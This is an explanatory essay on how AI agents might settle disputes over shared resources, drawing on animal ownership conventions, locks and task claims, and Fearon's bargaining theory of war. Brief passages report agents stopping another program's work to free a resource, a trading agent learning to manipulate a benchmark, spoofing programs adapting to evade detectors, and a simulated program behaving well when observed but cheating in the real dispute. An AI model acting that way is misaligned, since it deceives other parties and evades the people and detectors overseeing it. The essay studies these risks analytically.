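A visible difference between the agents would have allowed far better results. If they were numbered, two of them could use the resource in odd rounds and the other two in even rounds. They would never overload it, and each would get a unit every other round.

Giving all the agents the same personality could make the clashes worse. With three agents and one unit, three "optimists" overloaded the system in 89% of rounds. Three "contrarians", told to do the opposite of what most would do, overloaded it in 70%, presumably because they all made the same guess about the majority and acted against it. Only the group of three cautious agents, at 25%, did as well as agents that each made a request at random one third of the time would.

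### Rules that agents devise

More recent models can do better when they can talk to each other. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, gave five agents separate programming tasks but only one shared machine to run code on. Each agent had 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits to bid for time on the machine. In each round, the agents announced their bids, could send each other private messages, and voted on the order.

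The agents were told to go mainly by the bids, but they added rules of their own. One agent proposed breaking ties by lowest task number, calling this "the only rule every reasoning block can replicate without coordination". Another later applied it as the group's established rule. The students in Rome rarely managed to build this kind of arbitrary convention from random colours, though they could not talk to each other.

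Arrival order, the closest thing in this setting to first possession, had less influence. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 appealed to it in 27% of their rounds against each other, but copies of Claude Opus 5, a newer and larger model, did so in only 6%. One agent dismissed it as "not a merit signal". Agents of all eight models appealed to letting the shortest job go first, in 14% to 50% of rounds. That rule isn't arbitrary, because it reduces waiting. If one job takes 2 minutes and another takes 10, putting the short one first means somebody waits 2 minutes instead of 10. So agents that can discuss a dispute may look for a reason to favour one side before settling for who arrived first.

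The agents also made lasting deals, such as taking turns. With GLM-5.3, one of the models tested, alliances appeared in 27% of rounds when agents could remember earlier rounds and in none when they could not. These deals could later break down into bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues used other language models to classify the agents' behaviour. They have not established whether the rules and deals left the group better off.

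Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that a population of language-model agents can arrive at a shared convention without central direction. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents in that work as otherwise alike, with only two competing conventions. The population could develop a strong bias even when the individual agents had none. Agents could therefore plausibly settle on an ownership rule, but they could also settle on the opposite rule, in which the owner yields. A naming convention also benefits everyone who follows it, whereas an ownership rule requires one side to leave with nothing each time.

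*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which agents at OpenAI marked shared files and other resources with words such as "owner" and "HOLD". Nobody has yet measured how far other agents complied with these markers.

None of this tests whether agents respect possession as such. An equivalent of Kummer's baboon experiment would have two copies of an agent take turns being the first to use a machine. If the first user kept the machine both times, without the agents being instructed to act this way, they would be following the Bourgeois rule.

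### Locks and task claims

Developers can also build ownership into the system through task claims and locks, which both favour whoever came first. In a team of coding agents, a task claim records which agent is working on what, and a lock keeps others from changing a file or using a machine until its holder releases it.

Locks can slow a team of agents even when every agent respects them. Suppose a job takes four minutes and needs a certain file for one of those minutes. If agents lock the file only for that minute, four agents can work at full speed, and adding a fifth doesn't increase output. If they lock it for the whole job, only one agent can work at a time. Cursor, a company that makes software for writing code with AI, ran hundreds of agents on one body of code for weeks, and Kumar and colleagues cite its experience as an example of agents holding locks for too long. They also cite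 a case in which agents stopped another program's work to free a resource, which suggests that some agents will remove an owner that is in their way.

Computing systems commonly use locks that expire unless the holder renews them, so an agent that crashes can't keep a file forever. But a slow agent may return to a file that another agent has since locked, and both then have some reason to treat it as theirs. The system can avoid this role error by checking that an agent's lock is still valid before accepting any change from it.

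### Can both sides see who holds what?

This condition is easier to meet in software than in nature. With a shared list, every agent can see who claimed a task and when, even while the holder is busy elsewhere. But if two agents read the list before either has claimed a task, both will see that it is free and take it. The system therefore has to check that a task is free and record the claim in a single step, so that the second agent's attempt fails.

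Agents that can divide a resource may also need to see who did what. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) let Gemini Pro agents bid for network capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received a proportional share of the capacity. Suppose two agents each value the whole network at 2. If each is out for itself, both end up bidding 0.5, and each gets half of the capacity and gains 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9. In a ten-round game, the agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result.

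But the agents had been told that lower bids would benefit everyone, and that they should match low bids and punish high ones. When they were told to consider only the current round, they bid the selfish amounts. Cooperation also failed in larger groups when the agents saw only the sum of the bids, even though an agent needs only the sum to calculate its own payoff. Yao and colleagues think that the agents reason about fairness, which is hard to judge without knowing what each other agent did. An ownership rule would probably fail in the same way if agents could see that a machine was busy but not which agent was using it.

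### Does a clash cost an agent more than the prize?

An animal that loses a fight bears the injury itself, but when two AI agents overwrite each other's code, most of the loss falls on the people who wanted the code. An agent has a reason to avoid the clash only if its training or instructions make it care about that loss, or if the system takes something from it, such as credits or its place in the queue. This is an inference from how agents work, and no experiment here has measured what an agent gains or loses from a clash.

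Models respond to high stakes in games that state the payoffs. In Chicken, a close relative of the hawk-dove game, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) puts models in risky scenarios with the structure of such games. Both agents cooperated in 77% of the Chicken scenarios but in only 47% of those based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the worst outcome is less disastrous.

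*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that most models swerved about 90% of the time in Chicken, the rate at the game's mixed equilibrium. In the hawk-dove game, that rate would be stable if losing a fight did ten times as much harm as winning the prize did good. When the models learned how similar the other player was to them, they usually swerved even more often, and many always did. But one model, Gemma, never swerved when the other player was completely different. Some models reasoned that a player with nothing in common with its rival could go straight without much risk of the rival doing the same. Two players that each swerve 90% of the time crash in 1% of games and both swerve in 81%. Both swerving is a good result in Chicken, but if two agents both give up a time slot, it goes unused.

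The Bourgeois rule can't become established where an intruder gains nothing by retreating. Under Mori and Johnson's scoring, for example, if three agents each ask for one unit and only two are available, all three lose a point. If one agent held back, there would be enough for the other two, but the agent that held back would still lose a point.

Shared resources that wear out pose a similar problem, because the harm from taking too much falls on everybody. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies for games of this kind, some for selfish users and some for public-spirited ones. They then simulated users who copied whoever did better. In larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and everybody ended up with less.

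When software enforces a lock on a resource, agents don't need a damaging clash to settle who gets it, because the intruder can't get in. This is more like a locked door than an animal's respect for an owner, and it works only as long as agents can't get around the lock.

### Is anybody shut out for good?

Grafen's desperate floaters fight because they have nothing to lose, and an agent might be in the same position if others always held what it needed to finish its task. An agent that holds back too much can also go without the resource. About a quarter of Mori and Johnson's agents seldom made requests, and their longest spell without getting a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them got nothing in 100 rounds.

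In Kumar and colleagues' study, agents running short of time at first behaved a little like desperate floaters. When copies of GLM-5.3 competed with each other, those close to their deadline bid an average of 101 credits during the first task, while those with time to spare bid 46. By the third task the pattern had reversed, with agents close to their deadline bidding 70 on average and the others 225. Some agents that no longer had time to use the machine bid nothing. A floater without prospects has a great deal to gain from winning a territory, but an agent that is out of time has no reason to fight for a slot it can't use.

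In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built small worlds in which six agents competed for three paid tasks a day. Each agent lost energy to a daily charge and stopped for good when its energy ran out, which would take less than 13 days without work or help. The agents elected one agent to assign the tasks in half of the 12 main worlds, and the system assigned them at random in the rest. Elected agents gave themselves more of the work, and inequality was higher than under random assignment, but the longest time any agent went without a task was shorter, averaging 4.2 days instead of 5.7. Agents could also give each other energy, and 32 of 34 gifts to agents that couldn't meet the next daily charge were large enough to cover it. But no agent could take a task from another, so the experiment can't show whether agents without work would have tried.

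Kumar and colleagues worry that if agents of newer models form alliances that agents of cheaper models can't join, people who use the cheaper ones will always be at a disadvantage. That would be a divisive asymmetry in Grafen's sense. Their agents break ties by task number, which avoids the problem as long as every new task brings a new number. If each agent instead kept one number for all its tasks, the same agent would come last in every tie.

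## Could AI agents settle disputes by revealing what they can do?

Ownership rules and tie-breaks ignore who would win a fight. If two AI agents knew that, they could divide the resource roughly as the fight would divide it on average, and avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon (1995) made this argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asking why they don't agree beforehand on what the war would decide, since both sides always lose something by fighting.

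### The deals that beat a fight

In Fearon's example, two rivals can share $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose that A wins with probability p, the prize is worth 1, and a fight costs the rivals c_A and c_B. A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Fearon calls the space between these limits the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs. If A wins 70% of fights over the $100 and each side still loses $20, both prefer any split that gives A between $50 and $90.

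An animal that learns it is weaker usually has to leave with nothing, but AI agents can divide processor time or pay each other in credits. If only one agent can use a resource, they can draw lots, with odds that match each agent's chance of winning a fight. Fearon gives the example of Mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Such deals still give agents a reason to become more dangerous, even if nobody ever fights. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, both ends of the range move $20 in its favour.

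The argument also doesn't single out one deal. In the running hawk-dove example, two equals would each rather get nothing than fight, so every possible split is in the range of deals both prefer to fighting. The rivals need some other way to choose one.

### Why rivals fight anyway

Suppose each rival is sure it would win the $100. Each then values a fight at $80, and no split gives both that much. Fearon points out that rational rivals should be able to correct this mistake, since each knows the other may have information it lacks, and both would gain by sharing what they know. He therefore asks why they don't.

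His answer is that each side also wants a good deal. Suppose the rivals are equally strong and are disputing $100. A makes a demand, which B can accept or fight over. A fight costs A $20. It costs B $10 in 40% of cases and $40 in the other 60%, and only B knows which. B insists on keeping $40 if a fight would cost it $10, but would settle for $10 if a fight would cost it $40. If A demands $60, B always accepts. If A demands $90, it gets $90 in 60% of cases and a fight worth $30 to it in the rest, for an average of $66. So A demands $90, and 40% of these disputes end in a fight.

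B could tell A that it would lose little by fighting. But if this made A demand less, B would say it whether or not it was true, so A has no reason to believe it. A claim is informative only if a weaker or less determined rival would not make it, as with displays that are too demanding for weak animals. Fearon adds that among states, actions that meet this condition, such as mobilising troops, often create a real risk of war.

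In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's state secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't just tell the Russians how good its army was, because they would not have believed it, and revealing its plans would have made it harder to win.

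Rivals that know everything about each other can still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose two rivals are competing for $100, and whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. After the cost of fighting, attacking first is worth $55, and no split of the $100 gives both sides that much.

A change in strength can have the same effect. Suppose two agents, A and B, want a machine that is worth 1 per week, and each week counts for 10% less than the one before, so keeping it for good is worth 10. B would win a fight for it 70% of the time this week, but only 40% from next week, when A gets an upgrade. Fighting costs B 2.

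If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits until A has upgraded, A will leave it no more than it could get by fighting then, which is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, worth 1.8 today. Even with the machine to itself this week, B would get only 2.8 by waiting, so it attacks. A would promise B a larger share to prevent this, but nothing would make A keep the promise after the upgrade. Fearon's rising state can avoid the war by giving up some of its new strength, and A could likewise delay or limit its upgrade.

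### What would make an agent's claim believable?

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) treat private information as a cause of conflict between AI agents. They warn that more capable models may not solve the problem by default, because the problem comes from agents' incentives to withhold information.

If agents could prove how strong they are, most of them would have a reason to do so. Suppose agents win 30%, 50% or 70% of their contests, each type is equally common, and any agent can prove its win rate. Rivals at first treat an agent that proves nothing as average, at 50%, so the 70% agents prove their strength. The average among the rest falls to 40%, so the 50% agents prove theirs too, and rivals can conclude that the remaining agents are the weakest. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if proving strength uses up time or other resources,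 or if rivals aren't sure that an agent has the means to prove anything.

**Tests by a third party.** An independent tester could run both agents on the same tasks. An agent that hasn't seen the answers can't easily score above its ability, but it can deliberately score below it. Tests are therefore better at exposing a bluff than at finding strength that an agent wants to hide, as Japan hid its strength in 1904. The results are also useful only if the agent in the dispute is the one that was tested, and Hammond and colleagues note that a developer might claim to run one kind of agent while running another.

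Cryptography could let an AI agent prove that its model passed a test without giving the model away. Hammond and colleagues point to methods for proving that a particular model carried out a particular computation, and some of these proofs can keep secret the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The proof would establish the score, but somebody would still have to find out whether that score predicts who wins a contest over a server.

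No animal can read its rival's plans, but an AI agent's rival could, at least in theory, read the agent's code or run a copy of the agent to see what it would do. Hammond and colleagues wrote that such transparency had yet to find practical applications, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) cautions that revealing source code may be impractical. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), theorists have found that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

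A record of an agent's past contests is useful only if rivals can tell whose it is, so Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier. But agents with a reputation to protect have another reason to fight. Fearon thinks that states sometimes fight costly wars to avoid looking weak, and that a rising state may seek a war to show it is stronger than others realise.

### When proof helps the rival

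*Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in markets for information. Buyers want to check information before they pay for it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. An agent that breaks into a system to prove that it can has the same problem if its rival can watch and copy the method.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study a version of this problem in which disclosure exposes a weakness. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 2's army may be weak or strong, and it has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing the army would discover where this point is, and country 1 could then attack it.

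Suppose that the territory is worth 100, that war costs each country 20, and that country 2 would win 30% of the time if weak and 70% if strong. A weak country 2 accepts an offer of 10, while a strong one insists on 50. If country 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 10 and accept the risk of war. It then averages 58, compared with 50 if it makes the higher offer. Suppose also that an attack on the weak point would gain country 1 10 and cost country 2 15. A strong country 2 then has these options:

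| What a strong country 2 does | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps inspectors out and fights** | 10 | 50 |
| **Lets inspectors in unconditionally** | 60 | 35 |
| **Lets them in only if country 1 commits to offering 70 and not attacking the weak point** | 30 | 70 |

Letting the inspectors in unconditionally would avoid the war, but country 2 would rather fight. The conditional deal leaves both countries better off than war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when devices can make such commitments binding, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could secure while the others try to punish it.

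Their theorem doesn't determine which of those outcomes occurs. If country 2 always got a share equal to its chance of winning, country 1 would average 54, less than the 58 it gets by making low offers and sometimes fighting. If country 2 got 10 when weak and 60 when strong, country 1 would average 70. Both arrangements can be equilibria, so the two sides can still bargain over which one to use.

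Country 2 doesn't need conditional disclosure if it can prove its strength without revealing the weak point. It would then offer the proof without conditions, and country 1 would offer it 50. A proof that reveals a single fact would let an AI agent do the same. An agent that can prove its ability only by handing over its code or weights may expose flaws that a rival can exploit, and DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that such agents may need conditional disclosure.

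If each side discloses only when the other does, both could wait forever. The simplest program that avoids this cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates its rival and does whatever the rival would do against it. The rival may simulate it in turn, but if the probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, cooperating means revealing the private information and playing the agreed part.

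Because there is a small probability of unconditional cooperation, a cheat can occasionally profit. The method also assumes that a program can't tell whether it is in a simulation. A program that could tell would behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real dispute. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their results as an upper limit on what agents could achieve, and said in 2022 that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities.

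Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could commit itself to erasing whatever a rival shows it, which a human inspector can't do. They also warn that binding commitments make threats more credible. For example, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would work better if the attacker could guarantee to restore the files.

The ability to prove something can also hurt the agent that has it. In one game in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI knows whether the side it defends is strong or weak and can reveal this publicly. When its side is strong, the AI has to say so, because the attacker would take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. The attacker can therefore also tell when the defender is weak. The AI's side would do better if the AI could bind itself in advance to say nothing, but a promise isn't credible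 because the AI would break it whenever its side was strong. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) likewise shows that a party able to present hard evidence can end up worse off than one that has none.

### What agents do when they can talk

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested whether talk reduces conflict between language-model agents. In each round, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was to attack a rival that did nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was to do nothing and be the victim. Four models played 20 games each in every version:

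| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| **Two agents, unknown number of rounds** | 65% |
| **Three agents** | 81.3% |
| **Two agents, exactly ten rounds** | 100% |
| **Two agents that can send messages** | 42.5% |

Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing of the attacks doesn't fit this well. The agents could read each other's messages only from the second round, and almost every attack came in the first. His averages imply just one later attack with messages and one without, so most of the difference must have arisen before either agent had read a message. Perhaps the agents held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because they were writing something their rival would see.

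The agents in the game also don't differ in strength, so they could reveal only their intentions. A closer test of Fearon's argument would privately tell each agent its chance of winning a fight, let the two divide a prize or fight over it, and compare the outcomes when they can only talk and when they can prove their claims.

Language-model agents can deceive and persuade one another in Werewolf and Avalon, games in which some players have to hide which side they are on, according to work reviewed in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). These games reward lying, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents would bluff in an ordinary dispute.

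AI agents can learn to deceive without being assigned a liar's role. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent, trained only to maximise its profit, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders about the market. They also describe work on spoofing, in which a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders it doesn't intend to fill. As detectors improved, a spoofing program could adapt to evade them, but its adapted orders misled other traders less. So a detector can reduce the value of bluffing even if it doesn't catch every bluff.

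### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

A stag that outroars its rival today will probably still be stronger tomorrow, but an AI agent's ability can change within minutes if its developer installs a newer model or gives it more processors or another tool. Earlier test results and victories are then out of date, so the agent would have to prove what it can do at the time of the dispute. A known upgrade date can itself cause a fight, as with the two agents and the machine.

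An animal that bluffs also risks injury from a stronger rival. Hammond and colleagues point out that deployers can easily create or destroy AI agents. If an agent is caught bluffing, its deployer can shut it down and start a copy under another name, with no injury and no bad record. The penalty would have to fall on something that outlasts the agent, such as a deposit that the deployer loses, and an identifier would have to link the agent to its deployer.

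Copying also makes some assessments easier. Rivals that test one copy learn about every other copy with the same model, tools and resources, whereas a stag's roar reveals only that stag's strength. Two such copies in a dispute with each other don't need a test, since each can expect to win half the time. They could split the resource evenly or toss a coin for it, provided something makes the loser accept the result.
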